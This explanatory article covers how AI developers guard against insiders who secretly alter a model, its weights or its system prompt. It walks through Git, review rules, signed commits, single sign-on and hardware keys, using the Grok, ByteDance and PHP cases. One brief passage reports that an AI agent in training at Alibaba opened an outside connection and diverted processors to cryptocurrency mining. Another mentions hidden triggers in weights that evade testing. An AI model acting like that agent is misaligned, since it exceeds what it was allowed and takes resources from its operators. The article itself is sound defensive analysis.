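# How AI developers stop one insider from secretly altering a model or its prompts

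## The path from an employee's edit to a live AI service

An AI chatbot's model gets its behaviour from its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. The company also runs filters, settings, programs that carry messages back and forth, and a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of any user's message. Employees change these parts all the time to improve them. Insider modification is a change to the model, its prompts or the surrounding software by someone who has legitimate access but lacks the authorisation the company requires. The controls against it sit along the deployment pipeline, the chain of steps that carries a change from an author's computer to the live service.

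The system prompt is the easiest part to follow through the pipeline. It is ordinary text, edits take effect without retraining, and unauthorised edits altered the answers of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. Even an approved, well-meant line can do measurable damage. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, and the line shipped on 16 April. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing prompt lines one at a time. One test showed that the line caused a 3% drop, and the company withdrew it on 20 April. The first tests missed this small effect even though nobody was hiding it, so tests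 alone would be a weak guard against a line that affected only a narrow set of questions.

### From the laptop to the server

Suppose an engineer wants a chatbot to give shorter answers. Its system prompt is a text file containing the line "Keep answers under 200 words", and she wants to change 200 to 100.

The employee first makes the edit on her own laptop. Most software teams keep their files in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. They store the shared collection, called the repository, on their own server or with a hosting company such as GitHub. Anyone allowed to read the repository can copy it and change the copy freely without users noticing any difference.

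Next she makes a commit. As the official handbook of Git explains, she marks the changed file for inclusion and then saves a snapshot of the whole project. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* lists what goes into the commit besides the snapshot: the author's name and email address, a message describing the change, and a pointer to the commit that came before it, its parent. All of this happens on the laptop, even on an aeroplane with no connection. The name and address come from the laptop's own settings, so a commit can carry the name of a colleague who never saw it. The remedy in SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* is for the server to record which authenticated account submitted the commit. (SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user. The threat list is a working draft.)

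Her commit belongs to a branch, a separate line of work that Git stores as a movable pointer to one commit. She uploads her branch to the server, where another branch, usually called main, points to the company's official version. Whoever can move main therefore decides what the official version is. GitHub has five access roles, and its *Repository roles for organizations* recommends the middle one, Write, for people who actively upload code. Microsoft's *How does GitHub organization and permissions work?* calls Write the standard permission for most developers. So roughly all of a project's developers can upload a branch. Whether they can also move main depends on the company's rules for it, including any rule against force pushes, which are uploads that replace existing history.

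To get her change reviewed, she opens a request to merge her branch into main. The server displays the old line beside the new one, automated tests run, and a colleague approves or objects. The author, the eligible reviewers and sometimes robot accounts can act on the request. Robot accounts are a risk because the server counts an employee who controls one with reviewing rights as two people. SLSA suggests barring such accounts from contributing and reviewing, or asking for more human reviews. A reviewer can read a one-line prompt change in full, but can't tell from reading it how the model will respond.

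Once the conditions are met, the employee or the reviewer presses a button and the server merges the branch. This usually creates a merge commit, which has two parents, one from each line of work. The repository's administrators can change the conditions, and one acting alone could suspend the review rule just long enough to upload a change. Staff of the hosting platform can bypass the rules entirely. SLSA lists two-person approval and a log of administrators' actions as countermeasures for both groups.

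A build system then fetches main and turns it into a package that servers can run. For a prompt file, the build may do little more than copy the text. The people who own the build's configuration or administer the build machines can influence the result. SLSA therefore separates source integrity, meaning that the source reflects what the producer intended and went through the expected process, from build integrity, meaning that the package comes from that source. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders planted a program on the build platform that inserted malicious behaviour during each build, so a reviewer reading the source would have found nothing wrong.

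Deployment puts the package on the servers, often on a small share of them first. Release engineers, the staff on call and the release tool's own account can normally do this. At Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file straight to the storage from which customers downloaded, bypassing every earlier step. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that nobody hold standing access to production-critical systems. Employees would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. The company wrote then that it was still putting this into practice.

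The last step is the running server, which reads the prompt, places it ahead of each user's message and sends both to the model. Operators with access to the machine can alter the copy it reads, and a cloud provider's staff may be able to as well. Some services instead keep the prompt in a settings database that the live servers check every few minutes. An authorised employee can edit the prompt there through a web form, and users get the new version within minutes, without a commit or a build. The company then has to apply its approval rule and logging to the database, because a rule on the main branch doesn't cover edits made elsewhere.

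### Other parts that shape the answers

The prompt is one of several places where an employee could change the service's behaviour. Job titles differ, but companies usually divide access roughly like this.

| Part | Effect on the service | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Determine how the model responds to any text | Training teams and staff who can write to the weight storage |
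| Training data and training configuration | Shape the weights of the next version | Researchers, data teams, some contractors |
| Filters | Block or replace requests and answers | Safety and policy teams |
| Routing | Sends each request to a particular model or version | Infrastructure teams |
| Live settings | Set such things as reasoning effort, length limits and feature switches | Product and operations staff |

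Settings can matter as much as prompts. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. Users complained that the product seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A separate change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful. The bug had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests. The company had authorised these changes, so none was an insider modification, but they suggest how hard an unauthorised one would be to spot from outside. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from ordinary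 variation, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Developers need a reliable record of changes because it is hard to work out from a model's behaviour what was changed.

Sources disagree somewhat about how far ordinary software controls apply to model weights. In 2023 Anthropic described producing and deploying a model as almost identical to building and deploying software. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) stresses that developers write a program's instructions explicitly, while a model learns its behaviour from enormous datasets, so poisoned training data can bias the model without leaving an obvious trace in it. Both points hold, because a company can control who replaces a weight file much as it controls who replaces a program, but a reviewer cannot read a few hundred billion numbers the way she reads a line of a prompt.

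### Hashes and digital signatures

Many of the controls rest on two pieces of cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file's contents. Git has long used a procedure called SHA-1, which produces 40 characters. *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter on Git's internals, gives the example of a file containing only the word "sweet", which always gets the hash aa823728ea7d592acc69b36875a482cdf3fd5c8d, regardless of the file's name or which computer calculates it. Similar contents do not get similar hashes. Sink, in *Git*, hashed four nearly identical strings and got results with no visible resemblance, two of which begin 782d09 and a62782. Changing 200 to 100 in the prompt file would also produce a completely different hash.

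Git identifies each commit by a hash calculated partly from its parent's ID. Git's *Data Assurance* points out that nobody can therefore alter an old file, date or message without changing the ID of every later commit. But a person who rewrites the history gets a new chain that is consistent with itself, so only a person or system that has kept an old ID will notice the difference. A repository is also no more secure than its hash function, as LWN, a news site for free-software developers, notes. NIST, the US standards institute, deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, and the Git project plans to make the newer SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0.

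Because a hash does not identify a person, the engineer adds a digital signature, which uses a pair of matching keys. She keeps one key secret and publishes the other. Her computer, or a small device attached to it, combines the secret key with the hash of her commit to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that commit and that key. If a colleague later changes her 100 to 10, the hash no longer matches and the check fails, and the colleague cannot produce a new signature in her name without her secret key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* gives the uses of signatures as detecting unauthorised modification and authenticating the signer, and adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it. A valid signature does not show that the change was wise or approved, or reveal whether somebody else was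 using her key.

### Why security has mostly meant theft

In information security, confidentiality means keeping information secret, and integrity means keeping it free of unauthorised change. Copying the weights to a competitor breaches confidentiality without changing the chatbot, whereas the engineer's unapproved edit breaches only integrity. Banerjee and Aarne apply integrity to the weights, the training data and the infrastructure that trains and runs the model.

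Work on securing weights has concentrated on theft. The report that Banerjee and Aarne treat as the main framework for confidentiality, from the research organisation RAND, is subtitled "Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models". They found no equivalent that sets out threats and security levels for integrity. The focus on theft is understandable, because weights are expensive to produce and cheap to copy, a thief can use them at once, and the loss is permanent. Tampering is less profitable for criminals, so Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of likely attackers.

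Some safeguards, such as requiring two people to access the weight storage, hinder both theft and tampering. Others help with only one. A cap on how much data can leave the network slows the theft of a file of many gigabytes but does not stop an employee from changing three digits in a prompt. Tampering has received more attention in general software security, though the standards for the early steps of the pipeline are recent. SLSA (2025) added its track for writing, reviewing and managing source code only in version 1.2, released that November.

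### Careless, malicious and impersonated insiders

According to SLSA, code can change after passing its checks "unintentionally or from insider threats or compromised accounts". A careless insider who means no harm might put a prompt edit live because the reviewer has gone home. This is still insider modification because the edit lacks the required approval.

A malicious insider uses legitimate access for a purpose the company would refuse. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the repository uploaded a change that redirected funds to himself. Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign intelligence service as motives. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attack the integrity of an AI system, and less likely to do so than nation-states. This rating is a judgement and isn't based on a count of incidents.

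An impersonated insider is an honest employee whose account or key an outsider has taken over. The outsider's requests reach the server under a familiar name with the usual permissions. Strong login devices are meant to prevent this, but they don't stop a malicious employee who logs in as herself. Her main obstacle is having to persuade someone else to approve her change. Compulsory tests and reviews are most effective at catching mistakes by careless employees, who have no reason to evade them.

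The controls are meant to ensure that none of these people can make a change alone and that every change leaves a record its author cannot erase. The first requirement has to hold for every route into the service. If changes to the main branch need a second person's approval but one operator can edit the live settings unaided, the smallest sufficient group (the fewest people who can together put a change into production by any route) is still one. The second requirement means keeping the record where the change's author cannot alter it, and it matters most when the first fails. SLSA says its rules do not address two colleagues who collude, a harmful change that looks harmless, or a reviewer who approves without reading. In those cases the change goes through, and investigators depend on the record to find out who proposed and approved it.

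## Known cases of insiders changing AI systems

In three publicly reported cases since 2024, an AI company blamed one of its own people for changing a system without permission. Two involved the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The third involved the training of a model at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nearly all the detail comes from the companies, which had reasons to present each event as one person's fault.

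### February 2025: an instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, an X user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of the system prompt of Grok 3, which xAI had released days earlier. The prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Walls could still get the model to criticise both men despite the instruction.

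Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change on X. He said an employee had pushed it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He did not say when the line went live, but Grok 3 had been public for about a week at most, so the line cannot have affected its users for longer than that.

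Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Another user replied that of course they couldn't, and accused Babuschkin of damage control. Babuschkin's wording leaves unclear whether xAI required a second person to approve such changes. If it did, the employee broke a rule that nothing enforced. If it didn't, the edit was unwelcome but hardly unauthorised, and most of the fault lies with the company.

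He also argued that the system was "working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt and they had found the line. Openness did help here, but only after the line was live and only because somebody happened to look.

### May 2025: the South Africa replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute, in replies to people who had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of their questions: how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned, and what happened in a wrestling match. Users noticed because the replies were so clearly off topic, and the broadcaster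 CNBC reproduced them.

xAI posted its explanation on Thursday 15 May, and VentureBeat printed the text. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," xAI wrote. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that night that the company had reversed the change. xAI gave no time for the reversal, so the change may have lasted anything up to about 43 hours, the interval between the edit and that report.

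xAI did not name the person, publish the wording of the edit or explain how it got past review. Nor did it disclose what happened to the staff involved. VentureBeat could not tell whether the motive was political, a grievance or an experiment that went wrong. "Circumvented" could cover several routes, and each needs a different repair. An administrator might have suspended the review rule, for example, or somebody might have edited a live copy of the prompt outside the repository. xAI promised measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which suggests that at least one of them could. The smallest sufficient group that night was therefore probably one person, though the company did not give a number.

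Some of the coverage also quoted Grok. When a user on X asked about the incident, the chatbot generated a reply blaming "some rogue employee". When CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the claim, it generated a denial. Neither reply is evidence of what happened, because a chatbot has no access to its developer's editing records unless someone supplies them, and it can produce a plausible account from news reports or the question itself.

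In the same statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review and comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed. Only the added checks would prevent a repeat, while publication and monitoring would help people notice one sooner.

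### July 2025: harm without a known rogue edit

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. A retrospective published in Grok's name attributed the posts to text in the system prompt, including a line that described the chatbot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, does not mention whether anyone at xAI had approved that line. The line reads like an ordinary instruction about tone, one that a product team might well approve without foreseeing the result.

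Two other faults that xAI acknowledged that month make a clearer contrast, because the company's explanation involves no edit. Willison (2025) quotes its 15 July statement about Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, to match the company's view. xAI adjusted the prompts to address both faults and posted the details on GitHub.

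According to that account, the offensive answers came from how the model handled simple questions, and an authorised prompt edit fixed them. As with Anthropic's faulty updates to Claude Code, no one could tell from the answers alone whether a malicious employee had caused them.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

Outsiders can check, at least in part, whether xAI has kept its promise to publish its prompts. The company created the public repository. In November 2025, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. It misdates the first Grok incident to February 2024. At that time the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as the text that xAI inserts before requests from outside software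 developers.

The updates have been less regular than that verdict implies. Willison searched the repository's history in July 2025 for the line blamed for the antisemitic posts and did not find it. He described xAI's update process as manual and "clearly not adequate", and suggested that the company automatically publish each new prompt when deploying it. In late October 2025 xAI's GitHub page still listed the repository's last update as 2 September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a project-tracking page, dated the last commit to six months before 31 May 2026, although its summary describes the repository as actively updated. By then xAI was running a newer model. Releasebot's *xAI Updates & Release Notes* lists features for Grok 4.3 on grok.com in May 2026. xAI seems more likely to have neglected the repository than to have left its prompts unchanged for half a year while changing the model.

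A public copy of the prompt that is updated by hand is weak protection against an insider. Somebody who edits the live prompt directly has no reason to update the copy, so readers of the repository would still see the approved text. They could compare it with what the chatbot prints when they ask for its instructions, which is roughly how the February line was discovered, but that check is also unreliable. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its prompt. Babuschkin had earlier written, in a post he later deleted, that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. Willison first thought the refusal was a deliberate restriction, then noted that it might be a display fault. When another user obtained a prompt, Willison could not tell whether it was Heavy's own or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy might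 have found by searching.

Outsiders cannot see the extra checks, and xAI's statements on the incident do not describe them. xAI (2025) sets out general policies for handling serious risks from the company's models, but a policy document cannot show whether one employee can still edit a prompt alone.

Even if the monitoring team spotted a bad prompt change within minutes, that would help only if someone acted on its warning, and a quick response is not guaranteed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) cites research that found Grok had created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, some of them depicting children. The index does not attribute the images to an insider. xAI responded on 4 January 2026 by blaming users and announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people on 15 January, so it evidently knew about the problem for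 at least eleven days before announcing the limits.

### ByteDance: a dispute over sabotaged training

According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleged that a doctoral intern tampered with code in June and July 2024, while a team in its advertising and commercial technology arm was training a model for a research project. ByteDance dismissed him in August. The case became public only in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that the sabotage had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors used to train models and had cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures exaggerated and said its official projects and other business were unaffected.

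Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, describes an internal disciplinary notice from November in which ByteDance said the intern had acted out of anger at how his team allocated resources and had caused a significant waste of them. The company also reported him to two industry associations and his university. He repeatedly denied any wrongdoing, according to an unnamed source quoted by a Chinese newspaper. ByteDance then sued him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million) in damages, another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Suing an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The company declined to comment on the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages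 From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024).

These reports don't explain what the altered code did, how the company discovered it, or which safeguard should have stopped an intern from changing a training run. The size of the loss is also unclear. The company claimed far less in damages than the rumoured cost, but it may have limited its claim against a student for reasons unrelated to what it lost.

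*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, treats the case as a sign that even junior insiders could seriously threaten AI models, but acknowledges that information on it is limited. If the allegation is true, an intern was able to interfere with training over two months, which supports part of that claim. The case does not show that he could have altered a model that customers used. Because he denies the accusation, the case depends on whether the company can prove who made each change.

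### How little the public record shows

The ByteDance case is the only example of sabotage that Reese and colleagues give in their discussion of insiders. Their other examples concern theft: engineers accused of taking Tesla's self-driving code to a Chinese company, a Google employee charged over AI trade secrets, and an engineer Yahoo sued over copied source code. Theft may be more common than sabotage. It is also easier to recognise, because a stolen file can turn up at a competitor, while a secretly altered model continues to answer questions.

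More recent lists of incidents add little. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, none of the entries on current harms for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral describes an employee altering a model or prompt without permission. The entries do include related problems. Hackers stole 450 of Mistral's repositories, containing source code and training data. At Alibaba, an AI agent in training opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, which the cloud firewall detected before the researchers did. The institute compiled these entries to grade companies on the harm their products do, so an insider change that a company found and quietly reversed would probably not appear in them.

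The two Grok cases became public because they were unusually easy to see. The February line was in a prompt that users could extract, and it named the company's owner. The May change affected replies on a public social network, and those replies were so unrelated to the questions that people posted them as jokes. An edit that slanted answers to a few questions about one company or one election, in private conversations, would have been harder to notice, and a hidden trigger in the weights would be harder still. Reese and colleagues describe such triggers as dormant during normal testing and consider the usual methods of finding them computationally infeasible for today's large language models. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident in training, so investigators who find a flaw may not be able to tell whether anyone put it there.

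These cases are a poor basis for ranking companies. Two of the three come from xAI, perhaps because its controls were weaker or because its prompts were easier for outsiders to read. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. Anthropic published the prompts for its website and mobile apps, but not for the service it sells to programmers. A line like the one from February 2025 could have stayed in a secret prompt for much longer.

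The public usually learns of cases that a company discovers internally only if the company announces them or someone discloses them. The institute's 2026 index scores nine developers' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10. Anthropic had the highest average, 5.7, xAI got 1.0, and four others got 0.5 or less. The index counts missing information as zero, so some scores may understate what the companies have. Still, employees at most of these companies would have little published assurance to rely on.

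Nobody can work out from the known cases what fraction of insider modifications become public, so the number of hidden cases is also unknown. Three known cases would imply about six in total if half of all modifications became public, but about 150 if one in fifty did.

The table lists each case with the relevant control. "Missing" means the company had no such control, and "skipped" means it had one but someone bypassed it.

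| Case | Control in question | Missing, skipped or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025: sources on Musk and Trump | Approval of prompt changes by a second person | Missing or skipped; Babuschkin's account fits both |
| xAI, May 2025: South Africa replies | Review of prompt changes | Skipped, according to xAI; the route is unknown |
| xAI, July 2025: antisemitic posts (contrast case) | Approval of the prompt line | Unknown |
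| The same | A public copy that matches the live prompt | Promised in May, but the line was absent from it |
| ByteDance, June and July 2024: disputed sabotage | Restrictions on who could change training code, and review of those changes | Unknown |

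## Tying each change to a person: single sign-on, hardware keys and signed commits

ByteDance accuses its former intern of altering training code, and he denies it. To settle a dispute like that, a company has to connect the change to an account and the account to a person. The login, the server's record of who uploaded what, and any signature on the commit each prove something different, and they can conflict.

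### One login for every system

Single sign-on lets a staff member use one central login for all the company's systems. An identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, confirms the person's identity to each system. Suppose the engineer who wants shorter answers opens the prompt repository in her browser. The login then works as follows.

1. The code host finds that her organisation requires single sign-on and redirects her browser to the identity provider.
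2. The identity provider checks who she is, for example by asking for a password and a hardware key.
3. It creates an assertion, a short message that identifies her, names the code host as the intended recipient and expires within minutes. It signs the assertion with its own secret key.
4. Her browser carries the assertion back to the code host.
5. The code host checks the signature with the provider's public key, which an administrator stored there when setting up the connection. If the recipient and the time are also right, it looks up the account linked to that identity and lets her in.

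The code host never handles the password an employee gives the identity provider. It accepts the provider's assertion of who the employee is because the provider signed it, so anyone who controls the provider's signing key or settings can produce an accepted assertion for any employee.

According to GitHub's *About authentication with single sign-on*, GitHub links an employee's account to her external identity when she first signs in through the identity provider. Within an organisation, accounts and external identities are matched one to one. The account may be a personal one that she had before she took the job, or a managed one that the company creates and controls entirely. Outside collaborators, whom a company invites to particular repositories without making them members, don't have to use single sign-on, so a careful company doesn't let them approve changes.

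### What a hardware key adds

The arrangement depends on how well the identity provider checks the person in step 2. A fake login page can collect a password or a six-digit code sent by text message and enter it on the real site. A hardware key, a small device that uses a secret key without releasing it, prevents this. Most of these devices follow the FIDO2 standard. Websites use the part called WebAuthn. The W3C, the web's main standards body, published the latest version in August 2026 as *Web Authentication* (2026).

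The employee first enrols the device. As the industry group behind the standard explains in the FIDO Alliance's *How FIDO Works*, the device creates a new key pair for that one site and account, keeps the private key and gives the site the public key. At each later login the site sends a challenge, a fresh random number. The sample code from W3C uses 32 bytes, which allows 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the same challenge will in practice never come up twice. The browser adds the address of the page that is asking. Once the employee has touched the device, or entered a PIN or fingerprint, it computes:

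signature = Sign(private key, device data ‖ SHA-256(browser data))

The symbol ‖ means "joined end to end". The browser data include the challenge and the page's address. The device data include a hash of the site's registered name and a flag recording whether someone touched the device. The site then checks the signature with the stored public key and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

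Suppose a fake page, at an address one letter away from the real one, passes on a genuine challenge within a second of receiving it. The device has no key for the fake address, so it cannot answer. Even if it did, the answer would contain the fake address, and the real site would reject it. Changing the address afterwards would invalidate the signature. An answer recorded last week would also fail, because it belongs to an old challenge. *The cryptography behind passkeys* (2025), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, calls the link between the answer and the site's address "origin binding" and credits it with solving the phishing problem.

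Hardware keys protect against fake websites, but they rely on the browser to report the site's address correctly, so malicious software that controls the browser can undermine that protection. W3C describes the security as provided by the browser and the key together. Touching the key shows only that somebody was present. A PIN or fingerprint narrows down who it was, although several people may know the PIN or have stored their fingerprints on the same key.

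The same standard covers passkeys that synchronise between a person's phone, tablet and laptop. These suit consumers, but a company will usually want staff who can change a live AI service to use keys that cannot leave the device. A site can enforce this when an employee enrols, because the registration data show whether the key can be copied. The site can also ask for a device attestation, a signed statement of the device's model, and refuse models the company has not approved. In W3C's example for employers, the company posts the employee a security key it has already set up and sends a temporary PIN by another route. These precautions matter because the site will treat whoever enrolled the key as the employee from then on.

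### Access that outlasts the login

Single sign-on is most useful when somebody leaves or comes under suspicion, because the company can block one identity instead of searching through dozens of systems. Blocking it prevents new logins but may not end access the person already has.

Someone who steals an employee's login session can act as her without her hardware key. After she logs in, the site normally gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request so that she needn't touch her key for every page. Anyone who copies the cookie from her laptop can use it until the session ends. On GitHub the login lasts 24 hours unless the identity provider sets another period. Developers can reduce the risk by shortening sessions, requiring a fresh touch of the key before sensitive actions, and having a way to end all of a person's sessions at once.

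Git usually runs outside the browser, so uploads need another credential. This can be a personal access token, a long string that works like a password for programs, or an SSH key, a key pair for connecting securely to remote machines. The SSH key's private half is usually a file on the laptop, and Microsoft's *How does GitHub authentication work?* recommends protecting it with a passphrase.

When an organisation uses single sign-on, an employee must authorise each token or SSH key before it works on the organisation's repositories. She needs a linked identity to do this, and GitHub's *Authorizing an SSH key for use with a SAML single sign-on organization* explains that one past login through the identity provider is enough to create it. The authorisation then persists without a daily login. If the company blocks a departing engineer at the identity provider but leaves her in the GitHub organisation,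 her key may keep working. Administrators can revoke a token at any time, according to GitHub's *About identity and access management with SAML single sign-on*, but they have to remember to do so.

Deploy keys are harder to trace to a person because each is an SSH key attached to a repository instead of an employee. They usually let a build machine fetch code, but some can also upload it. An employee who kept a copy of one could use it after leaving, and the server's record would show the key and not her name. A company can limit deploy keys to reading, keep a list of who holds each one, and replace them when one of those people leaves. For employees' own uploads, Microsoft mentions SSH certificates issued by the organisation. The company can set these to expire within hours, so that a forgotten one soon stops working.

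### What is inside a commit

The server's record links an upload to an account. The commit carries names of its own, and these are much weaker evidence. The manual for Git prints a complete signed commit from 2016, with these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | eebfed94… | Hash of the project's complete list of files |
| Parent | 04b87179… | ID of the commit before it |
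| Author | A U Thor, with email address and time | Who supposedly wrote the change |
| Committer | C O Mitter, with email address and time | Who supposedly recorded it as a commit |
| Signature | A block of several hundred characters | The output of the signing program |
| Message | "signed commit" | Description of the change |

A commit's author and committer can differ, for instance when an engineer commits a change that a colleague emailed her. Both fields are free text from the laptop's settings, and the timestamps also come from the laptop.

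Git assembles the commit, passes it to a separate signing program and inserts the resulting signature, which covers every other field. The tree field is a hash of the folder listing, which contains a hash of each file and subfolder, so the signature protects the contents of every file in the project, including the 200 or 100 in the prompt. It also protects the earlier history through the parent's ID. Companies can sign model files on the same principle.

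The signature also covers the author's name, which prevents anyone from altering the name later but does not show that the name is true. In the manual's example, the signature belongs to "Eris Discordia", who is neither the author nor the committer. The checking program still reports a good signature, but warns that nothing shows the key belongs to its supposed owner.

A commit's signature does not record which account uploaded the commit or which branch it was meant for. An engineer might sign an experiment on a test branch, and a colleague could later merge it into main. Her signature would still be valid, although she never proposed that users should get the change. Git can also sign an upload, which ties it to a branch, but most companies rely on the server's log for this information.

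### The forged PHP commits of 2021

The best-known example of commits with unverified author names comes from PHP, a programming language used mainly for websites. On 28 March 2021 its official repository received two commits in the names of its founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and a leading developer, Nikita Popov. Both carried the message "[skip-ci] Fix typo", which PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) describes as an attempt to make them look trivial. The tag in brackets is a conventional way to skip automated tests. The commits planted a back door that would have let an outsider run commands on any server running PHP built from that source, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue entry *Compromise of PHP’s development team self-hosted Git server*.

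Popov reversed the first commit and withdrew Lerdorf's access. He later acknowledged that withdrawing access made little sense, because any account with permission to upload could have used Lerdorf's name. The second commit then appeared under Popov's own name. He checked the log of uploads made with SSH keys and found entries for the neighbouring commits but none for the two forgeries. He therefore wrote in the project's first announcement that everything pointed to a break-in on the server itself (Nikita Popov, 2021).

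By 6 April the project had dropped that theory. The server also accepted uploads over the web with only a username and password, a route Popov had not known about. The web server's log showed that the forger had logged in as Lerdorf, and later tried several wrong usernames before logging in as Popov. The passwords may have leaked from an old user database, though the project had no firm evidence of that. The CNCF entry repeats the older explanation.

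The names on the commits did match the accounts the forger had used, but only the access log could establish this. Even that log showed only which accounts were used, not who was typing. The forger was an intruder rather than an insider, but an employee with a colleague's password would have left the same entries. The lesson for an AI developer is to find every route by which a commit can arrive and log them all in one place.

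PHP moved its official repository to GitHub and made two-factor login compulsory. Several developers also proposed requiring signed commits, and Lerdorf supported this for the main repository. The rule would have stopped someone who had only a password, unless that password also let him register a new signing key. Three years later, Rethans (2024) asked his fellow developers in *Requiring GPG Commit Signing* whether to require signatures. One had thought the rule was already in force, and another worried that it would put off occasional contributors. A company can require signatures more easily because it chooses its staff's equipment and can set it up for them.

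### How a checker links a key to a person

A signature can be mathematically valid and still come from a stranger's key, so the checker needs a trustworthy list of who owns each key. On GitHub, employees who use GPG or SSH signatures add their public keys to their own accounts, so the list is only as reliable as the logins that protect those accounts. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit is labeled "Verified" if its signature matches a registered key and "Unverified" if the check fails, and it gets no label if it has no signature.

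By default, GitHub can mark a commit as Verified even if it names someone other than the signer as its author. If the named author has turned on an optional setting called vigilant mode, GitHub labels such a commit "Partially verified" instead, because the signature doesn't show that she agreed to it. The setting also marks unsigned commits in her name as Unverified. Repository administrators can block unsigned and unverified commits from a branch. This stops a forger who has no registered key, but an employee who signs with her own key can still name a colleague as the author.

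The choice of signing method decides where the secret key is kept and who vouches for it.

GPG is the older of the two common methods and takes more setting up. Its keys can expire, and their owners can revoke them. Expiry offers limited protection because anyone who has a primary key and its passphrase can extend the date, as one PHP developer pointed out in the discussion after Nikita's announcement. The usual remedy is to keep the primary key offline and sign with temporary subkeys.

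SSH signatures are the simplest to create, and an employee can sign with the same key she already uses to upload. But someone who steals that one key file may then be able to both upload and sign as her.

GitHub also accepts S/MIME signatures, which use certificates that an organisation issues to its staff, so nobody has to register keys one by one. GitHub checks these certificates against the public list of trusted authorities that Mozilla's browsers use, so certificates from a company's internal authority would fail the check.

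Employees can also keep a GPG or SSH key on a hardware device. Malicious software on the laptop then can't copy the key, but it can request signatures while the device is plugged in. If the device must be touched before it signs, each touch allows only one signature. GitHub labels signed commits the same way wherever the key is kept, so a company that requires hardware-held keys has to enforce that when employees register their keys.

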